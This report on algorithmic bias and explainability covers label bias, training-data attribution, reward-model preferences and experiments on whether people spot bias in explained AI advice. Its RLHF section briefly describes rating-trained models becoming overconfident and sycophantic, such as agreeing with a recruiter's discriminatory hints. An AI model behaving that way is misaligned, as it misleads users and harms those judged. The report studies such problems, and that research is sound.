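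### Why a faithful explanation would have missed it

Suppose a Black patient just below the threshold had asked why she did not qualify. A SHAP chart might have shown that low spending in the previous year reduced her score, and a counterfactual might have shown that she would have qualified with more hospital visits. Both explanations could be true. Changing her recorded race would have made no difference, because the product did not use it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would also have approved the use of cost.

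Feature attribution does not test whether the output is worth predicting. Someone who knew that the score predicted cost might have wondered whether cost was a good measure of need. To find out, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results that showed how ill the patients were.

They then trained three models in the same way, each on a different label and again without race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

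| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although all three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

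A regulator may be able to compare labels with a fairly small dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, were enough to identify the least distorted of these three labels. This only works if someone has recorded a better label.

### When there is no better label

Unlike a hospital, which can count illnesses, a university has no independent measure of which applicants deserve a place. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) looked for a way to learn from biased scores without copying the bias. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased versions by adding an average of b points to men's scores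 and subtracting b points from women's.

They first trained a model on text embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent whole documents such as essays and recommendation letters. They left out the applicants' recorded gender. To measure the model's bias, they made a male and a female version of each application and averaged the difference in predicted scores. They proved that, for an ideal model:

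bias = bias with true scores + 2b × (rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

The last term, which measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender, was 0.91. With b at 2.5, men received an undeserved lead of 5 points in the training scores. The bias with true scores was −0.64, so the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points in favour of men. At that level, the model ranked almost no women in the top 20%.

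Deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender did not remove every trace of it. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time before the deletion and 81.3% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tried making the embeddings uncorrelated with gender. This selected a weaker class, probably because it pushed men and women towards equal admission rates even where their qualifications differed.

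Isley and colleagues instead chose the features by hand. With the admissions staff, they listed 396 items that matter for admission, such as coursework, grades and work experience. GPT-5 models scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained a new model on these scores. Its gender bias was close to zero however large they made b. It selected more gender-balanced classes, with higher true scores, than any of the other methods.

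The models that used embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but they predicted the true scores less accurately. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, had already shown that extra features can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the labels are biased. A regulator who judges models by their accuracy against past decisions may therefore prefer the model that has learned the most bias from those decisions.

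A rubric does not protect against every kind of bias in the labels. When Isley and colleagues added a bonus for economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the rubric model still passed the gender test. But it selected a weaker class as the bonus grew, because the rubric included applicants' subjects and the model learned to overvalue some subjects. The toy bank would have the same problem if its rubric included living in the North. The researchers also wrote the rubric with staff from the programme and treated the programme's scores as the truth, so the experiment cannot detect a prejudice those staff share.

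The −0.64 is a reason not to assume that a biased model learned from biased labels. The model trained on the officers' real scores favoured women, but the researchers found no significant gender difference in those scores after accounting for the rubric items. They suspect that the embeddings missed some qualities that matter for admission and are more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute.

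### Estimating the effect of one training example

When a model has learned from millions of texts, nobody can check each one as if it were a label in a small dataset. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a particular output. The obvious way is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

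I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to be explained. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts something, and the gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z would change with each of the model's weights. The Hessian H describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H and dividing by the number of examples estimates how the weights would shift if z were missing. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(z′) estimates its effect on the output. A high positive score means the model would be worse at predicting z′ without z, so z helped to produce it.

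A model with a single weight shows the middle step. Suppose four loan officers gave an applicant 50, 50, 50 and 90 points, and the model predicts their average, 60. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the score of 90 is 60 − 90 = −30, and H is 1. Dividing −30 by the four examples gives an estimated shift of −7.5, so the estimated prediction without that officer is 52.5, while retraining gives 50. The estimate is rough because one officer supplied a quarter of the data. With 1,000 scores, the estimated shift would be within 0.1% of the true one.

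### Newspaper articles behind a stereotype

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used influence functions to trace a gender stereotype to individual documents. They trained word vectors on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and, separately, on a simplified version of Wikipedia. They measured bias with the word-embedding association test, which compared how close science and arts words were to male and female words. A document's contribution is the bias of vectors trained with it minus the bias of vectors trained without it.

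To make the calculation manageable, the researchers held some of the model's numbers constant so they could estimate the change in each word's vector separately. They then checked their estimates by deleting sets of documents and retraining the model. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual results.

The bias depended heavily on a small number of documents. Removing the 1,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association between men and science. On Wikipedia, removing the ten most influential documents cut the bias by 40%, while removing the ten picked by a simpler word-counting method cut it by only 4%. The results also held for word2vec, another way of making word vectors. Removing 10,000 *Times* articles, less than 1% of the total, reduced the effect size of the bias in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11.

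Most of the articles that increased the bias were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries. One article listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the glass ceiling in astronomy reduced the bias. The model learned a stereotype from these articles, but they may all have been accurate reports about a profession that had excluded women, so an auditor might find no errors in them to fix.

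Some of the effect came from the test itself. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few documents can move the vector of a rare word. A developer could game the test by deleting a handful of articles, which would improve the bias score but leave the stereotype in place for more common words.

### How far attribution reaches in large models

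The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models whose training data they controlled. For example, they removed all sentences with a certain grammatical pattern, retrained the model and confirmed that it had not learned the pattern. They then checked whether the original model's influence scores were highest for the removed sentences. The table shows the best result for the model trained on the most text from a general collection, measured as the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that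 contained the pattern or fact.

| What the model had learned | Share of relevant sentences |
|---|---|
| "There are few", but not "there are all" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | 35% |

Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". But an ordinary keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time. For facts, a model trained on Wikipedia mostly drew on sentences that mentioned Paris or France but not both. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that influential passages and passages that state the fact overlap more in larger models.

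None of these tests involved prejudice, which may be harder to trace because so many texts can contribute to it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's experiment on toxic language that gives some idea of the difficulty. The team ranked a small model's training documents by their influence on toxic outputs. Deleting the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The rankings had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and unusual words in harmless documents. When the team targeted small clusters of words instead of whole documents, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

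For now, a high influence score gives an auditor a reason to read a document but does not prove that the document caused a bias. Auditors can also examine the texts without tracing a bias to specific documents. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and classifies how favourably the text describes them. This shows which biases a model could have learned from the text, but not whether it learned them.

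### How raters' tastes become a model's habits

Human ratings can introduce biases that the original texts did not contain. Developers call the model that learns to predict raters' choices a reward model. It gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model expects raters to choose it 73% of the time.

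Training a language model to earn high scores can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score confident answers about 0.4 points higher. A language model that maximises its score will then sound confident every time, rather than 60% of the time, because the confident answer always scores higher. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

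Earlier studies found that raters often prefer longer answers, and that training on ratings can make models overconfident or too ready to agree with the user. A model that has learned to agree might go along with a recruiter who hints that mothers are unreliable, and a confident tone could make its discriminatory reasons more persuasive.

### Describing what raters reward

A reward model predicts which answer people will choose but does not explain why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that describes raters' preferences in plain language, without anyone having to guess them in advance. For each pair of answers, they subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder splits the difference into 32 components, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads examples and describes each component,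 for instance as "uses emojis". The researchers discard components whose descriptions fail a check on new examples, then calculate how much each remaining component changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. LMArena is a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment contain ratings that researchers commissioned, and the Reddit data come from users' votes.

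| What the answer does | Dataset | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | PRISM | −8 |
| Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
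| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |

The datasets often conflict. Reddit users like jokes and criticism, while raters in some of the commissioned datasets dislike them. Developers often combine such datasets, so the resulting mix of preferences may be one that nobody chose.

These figures are correlations, and some are easy to misread. Movva and colleagues read the Community Alignment examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. The raters did not seem hostile to environmentalism, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

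The features also leave out part of what influences raters. They improved on guessing by 67% as much as an ordinary reward model did. In a separate check on 5,000 pairs, at least one active feature matched the rater's own explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method can help developers correct ratings. On LMArena, people often voted for an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. But reversing votes replaces the users' judgement with the developers', so a regulator would want to know which votes the developers changed and why.

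The method can also show what a model cannot learn from a dataset. If both answers in every pair treat speakers of two dialects the same way, the ratings contain no information about whether people would object to unequal treatment. Hofmann and colleagues suspected that such a gap was why training on ratings had not reduced dialect prejudice. An auditor could look for this gap before anyone rates the answers, because the first steps of the method need only the answers.

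Pooling the ratings can hide disagreements between people. In Community Alignment, most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Some preferences also varied with raters' country, gender or politics. A single reward model will tend to follow the majority, even if the people who use the finished system have different tastes.

Other researchers put the sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, so that people can inspect what the model rewards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found components for mathematical reasoning and for ethical considerations such as privacy, both of which were associated with human approval. *SparseRM* (2025) looked for components that help distinguish true answers from false ones, and found one for untrue remarks and another for negation or disagreement. A reward model that relied on the second might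 favour an answer for contradicting a claim, even if the claim was true.

### The records a regulator would need

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias they found because they had the product's features, label and scores, and data on the patients' later health. Researchers outside a company rarely have all of these. The table lists what a regulator would need to repeat the main analyses.

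| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Does the label measure the right thing? | The exact definition of the label, each person's features, score and group, and an independent measure of the outcome that matters |
| Which documents contributed to a bias? | The training texts, separated by document, the model's weights and the training settings |
| What did raters reward? | Every prompt, both answers, the rater's choice, a code for each rater and an account of how the answers were produced |

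Auditors could not run these tests with only a general description of the data, such as the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, but the description could still prompt a useful question. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has auditors of medical models ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A company can answer that in a paragraph, and in the health-cost case an honest answer would have shown the auditor what to check.

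Regulators also need to know which version of the data trained which version of the model, and which examples, if any, the developer deleted or relabelled. To verify an influence score, they need to retrain the model without the suspected documents, or have the developer do it. This takes considerable computing power even for models far smaller than commercial ones. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of processor time on specialised chips for such models, including failed runs.

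Some of these records are too sensitive to publish. Obermeyer and colleagues released their code with an artificial dataset that imitates the patients' records. Other researchers can use it to check the calculations, but a regulator investigating a hospital would need secure access to the real records.

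## Whether people spot errors and bias when given explanations

An accurate explanation is useful only if its reader notices the errors or bias it reveals. The hate-speech study tested this on six people, too few to support firm conclusions. In larger experiments, members of the public, doctors, recruiters and bankers have judged advice from an AI system. Researchers often planted faults in the advice so that they could count how many the participants caught.

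### Five credit decisions, four kinds of explanation

The largest of these experiments comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit card applications. Participants saw each applicant's profile, the lender's decision and an explanation. They knew that an algorithm had helped the lender and could make mistakes. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for correct answers.

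Two of the decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm had used wrong data, and the explanation listed a debt collection account that was not in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and a low credit card balance. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

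The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces examples of the wording.

- The data list showed all six facts available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It warned that the algorithm did not always consider all of them.
- The feature explanation showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
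- The combined explanation added sources and averages to the feature explanation.
- The last version also stated the exact rule, such as accepting anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

The table shows the share of correct judgements among people who saw the data list, and how far the other groups differed from that share in percentage points. The last row shows how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

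| Decision | Data list | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relied on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked helped readers slightly when the algorithm had used wrong data, which they could check against the profile, but did harm when its reasoning was at fault. Only 31% of people shown the rule challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts, yet this group felt more confident than people shown the data list.

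The share of people who thought they had enough information rose from 62% with the data list to between 74% and 78% with the other explanations. People who saw the fuller explanations were also 16 to 18 points more likely to know which fact mattered most to the algorithm, but this did not help them see that it mattered too much. A lender that only surveyed its customers would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from this trial, and a quiz could have misled it too.

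### Two hypotheses and a simplified algorithm

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that people spot simple errors more easily when there is less to read. The feature explanation for one refusal contained a single fact, compared with six in the data list, so a wrong entry would stand out more. If a model used 50 features, this advantage might disappear.

The other hypothesis is that describing the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed it, instead of asking whether it makes sense. The evidence comes from the two combined explanations, which differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding the rule cut correct challenges from 71% to 59% when the algorithm relied on one fact, and from 36% to 31% when it ignored relevant facts. At the toy bank, a southerner with a score of 40 can likewise confirm that 40 is below the cut-off of 60, and may conclude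 that the bank made no mistake.

The trial was not designed to test either hypothesis, and the layout of the explanations suggests another possible cause. The data list put each applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000. The other explanations left income out if the algorithm had not used it, so readers had to find it in the profile and judge whether it was high. This could explain some of the difference between the data list and the other explanations, but not the effect of adding the rule. It also points to a weakness in any explanation that lists only the factors a model used, as American refusal letters do, because the reader cannot tell from it what relevant information the model did not use.

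The researchers built their algorithm, a small decision tree, from real credit files. They counted a refusal as wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Lenders also consider other things, and some might reasonably refuse a high earner with a recent debt collection account, so the people who accepted that refusal may have had a defensible view of lending.

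The choice of cases also favoured suspicious readers. Three of the four refusals were wrong, and the correct one was easy to recognise because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and had used 96% of their credit limit. The trial therefore cannot show how often each group would have challenged a correct refusal that looked doubtful. Every group also received an explanation, so the trial cannot show whether any of the explanations is better than none.

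### When the bias comes through a college

None of the FCA's planted errors involved discrimination. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice when a loan model is biased, and whether they then make fairer decisions. They trained models on real loans but gave each borrower an invented gender, assigned so that women were more likely to repay late. One model used gender directly. Another used the borrower's college, and some colleges were women-only.

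The 350 participants, all members of the US public, judged ten borrowers with the model's advice. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each feature counted for or against the borrower. The researchers then told everyone that the model failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some of the participants who saw the borrowers' colleges how strongly each college was associated with women. Participants then judged ten more borrowers.

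The table shows the statistically significant effects. "Full disclosure" means telling people about both the bias and the link between colleges and gender.

| What the researchers added | Feature behind the bias | Did more people notice unfairness? | Women's approval rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Gender | Yes | Fell |
| Chart | College | No | Fell |
| Full disclosure, for people without a chart | College | Yes | No clear change |
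| Full disclosure, for people with a chart | College | Yes | Rose |
| Chart and full disclosure together | College | Yes | No clear change |

Charts that named gender exposed the bias, but even then people approved fewer women than they did without a chart. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise unfair advice. Some participants who saw a women's college marked as a negative concluded that the borrower "didn't go to a good college". The charts raised accuracy, but the researchers had built the link between women and late repayment into the data, so following the bias could improve a participant's score.

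People with charts made fairer decisions once they knew about the bias and the proxy, though their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. They could then see which part of the advice to discount. But the disclosure mostly undid the harm from the charts, since people with both a chart and full disclosure did not make clearly fairer decisions than people with neither. In every condition, people made fairer decisions than the model alone.

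### The same advice with different words highlighted

An explanation can also change how much people trust advice without helping them judge whether it is right. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system gave them advice, and in most of its mistakes it followed stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors.

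The researchers had trained two models that gave the same advice on all 14 biographies. One used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "engineering". A third of the participants saw the first model's words highlighted, a third saw the second's, and the rest saw no highlighting.

People who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among people who saw the job-related words. They also rejected its advice more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the researchers' university. But they rejected good advice as well as bad. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 57% for people who saw job-related words and 59% for people who saw no highlighting, and these differences were not significant. Someone who always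 followed the AI would have scored 57%.

Highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal. Without highlighting, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Highlighting the gendered words reduced this gap from 19 points to 10, because people made fewer such mistakes about women and somewhat more about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An official who cares only about equal error rates might welcome the effect of the gendered words, but a man who lost an opportunity because of it would have a reason to object.

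A company could exploit these reactions. If two of its models give the same biased advice, it can deploy the one with the more respectable explanation, and people will be less likely to question the advice.

### Warning people about the model's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that explanations can make people's decisions fairer. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. Participants first watched a short video about the charts they would see. The charts showed how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to the bias. Each person also made decisions without AI and with AI advice alone, in varying order.

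Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The researchers measured bias as the difference between each person's accuracy for Black and white prisoners, ignoring which group did better. The average difference fell sharply when people had AI advice, and again when they had the charts.

But each person made only eight decisions without AI, compared with 32 with the charts, and a gap based on so few decisions can be large by chance. Someone who judges three of four Black prisoners and two of four white prisoners correctly has a gap of 25 points. The last column of the table gives the average gap expected from people with no racial bias who are right 60% of the time.

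| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Most of the apparent improvement could therefore have occurred even if nobody had been biased. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not.

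In the experiment, people's decisions to deny parole were also correct more often with the charts, at 63% on average, compared with 53% with advice alone and 45% without AI. This measure is also unstable when people make few denials, since someone who denies parole only once, and wrongly, scores zero. Telling people about a model's bias remains promising, partly because it helped some of Goyal and colleagues' participants. A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition.

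### Doctors and a model that looked at bones

Clinicians did poorly with biased advice despite their professional knowledge. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. For each of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, participants decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

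Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

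The clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps. With heatmaps, the drop was 9.1 points, according to the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

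These clinicians knew that bones do not show pneumonia, but they also had to realise that a coloured bone meant the model was using the wrong evidence. Healthcare Dive, a news site, reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggest that training might help, and that a written explanation might work better than an image. With a sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age", the reader would at least not have to interpret a picture.

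In other medical studies, adding explanations to AI advice made little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI advice. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses for fictional patients. Explained advice influenced them no more than plain advice, and the doctors who called the explanations useful were not the ones whose prescriptions changed most.

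*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a clearer benefit, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes people more willing to follow the advice will improve their accuracy, so the study does not show whether the explanations would also help people reject incorrect advice.

### Recruiters and bankers as overseers

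The EU's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen job applicant did well at sums or the chosen loan applicant returned more of the loan.

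The professionals worked either alone, with a fair AI, or with a discriminatory AI that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Those with an AI saw a grade for each applicant and pluses and minuses, based on LIME, for each characteristic. With the discriminatory AI, "male" might have two pluses and "female" two minuses. The researchers had also told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

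Professionals given the discriminatory AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI, which also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and people's own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

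People often went against the AI's advice, choosing the applicant it favored only about 55% of the time even when it rated that applicant much higher. They also had a financial reason to follow the advice, since most would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

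The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concluded from this study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The study is weaker evidence about explanations, because everyone who had an AI also saw the pluses and minuses. These explanations did not prevent discrimination, but they may have reduced or increased it. People can also copy biased advice that comes without reasons. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the racial bias in the AI's recommendations.

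### From lay readers to trained examiners

None of these experiments tested bank supervisors or officials who investigate discrimination. The results for clinicians and recruiters suggest that such officials should not rely on professional experience to spot errors and bias. Doctors are trained to diagnose patients, not to find errors in models, and bank examiners may be just as unfamiliar with how models go wrong. Examiners who spend much of their time checking whether firms follow their own rules might be especially prone to accept a bad rule if the lender has applied it correctly.

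Examiners have advantages that the participants lacked. Most participants judged one case at a time and could not ask for more information. An examiner can spend weeks on a model, request approval rates by group and find out which colleges or districts are proxies. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that this background information makes a feature chart much more useful. Examiners also rarely have to decide whether a particular applicant deserved a loan. They are more likely to ask whether the model uses gender, and a chart that listed gender helped even untrained readers notice when a model used it.

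The type of error matters for examiners too. If a model relied on a wrong income or a nonexistent debt, they can use an explanation to see which entries to check against the lender's records. To recognise that a model did not use an important piece of information, they need a list of the information available to it, which an explanation of its actual reasoning may leave out.

A supervisory authority could test whether explanations help its own staff find faults. It could give examiners several models with known faults, such as a hidden proxy or a missing feature, along with some sound ones. Half the examiners would receive explanations and the other half only the data and decisions. The authority would then count the faults each group found and the sound models it wrongly rejected. Asking examiners which material they preferred would not be enough, because the FCA's participants felt most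 confident with explanations that made them worse at the task.

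## What a regulator can establish from explanations and from direct access

An examiner usually gets explanations from the company under examination. That company chose the model and the explanation method, and it would be harmed by a finding of discrimination. Its developers want explanations to reveal faults when they debug a model, but the company is better off if the explanations it gives to a rejected loan applicant or a regulator reveal none. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call debugging a cooperative context and a disputed loan an adversarial one. They argue that post hoc explanations can help in cooperative contexts but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

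### Several valid explanations for one decision

A company can benefit from this without lying. Complicated models have no single correct measure of how much each feature contributed, so the company can choose among defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person, which was based on 12 features. SHAP gave a large share to the first feature, while a method based on DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, ranked the ninth feature highest. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant.

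The explanations a company can give also depend on which model it picks, even when the models are equally good. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. On breast cancer data, the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while the random forest, which was about as accurate, had none.

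SHAP compares each person with a reference group that someone has to choose. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example in which changing the group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another. In the toy loan model, too, the southern applicant with a good income and some arrears always scores 40, but the explanation of that score depends on the reference group.

| Reference group | Average score | Income | Arrears | Address |
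|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | +20 | −15 | −10 |
| Approved applicants | 73.3 | 0 | −20 | −13.3 |
| Northern applicants | 55 | +20 | −15 | −20 |
| Southern applicants | 35 | +20 | −15 | 0 |

Comparing applicants with others from their own district removes the address from the explanation, though the comparison may sound fair. Every row is arithmetically correct, so an examiner who checked only the bank's calculations would find nothing wrong. Several research teams have shown that companies can also falsify explanations outright.

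### Prescribing a method

A regulator could narrow the company's choices by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the reference group. The company would still choose the model, and the regulator would need grounds for preferring one method to another. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) offer a ranking that might seem to provide those grounds in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*.

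They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation omits features that mattered and whether similar people get similar explanations. ChatGPT proposed initial scores, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They then decided which properties each duty in the AI Act calls for, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties, 0.75 for preferable ones and 0.5 for partial requirements. For the duty to explain a decision to the person affected, the total is:

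score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Each part is a weighted average of the relevant scores, divided by 5. SHAP gets (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80, ahead of anchors at 0.68 and LIME at 0.40. SHAP also ranks first for the instructions that deployers receive (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but they did not run the same check on their own scores. SHAP's lead on explanations for individuals depends on its scores of 4 for both stability and resistance to manipulation. If both were 2, its total would fall to 0.67, just below the total for anchors. Their manipulation score covers tampering with the input but not a company's choice of reference group. They have no separate score for exposing bias, and in the hate-speech tests SHAP hardly tracked one model's bias. They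 describe their totals as a guide to promising methods, not proof of compliance, so a bank could not defend an explanation just by pointing to SHAP's rank.

### Checking explanations afterwards

A regulator could instead collect many decisions with their explanations and check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can take an impractical amount of data. A local explanation describes how the model treats people similar to one applicant. To test it, the regulator needs decisions about those people, and when the data have many features, there may be almost no one similar enough.

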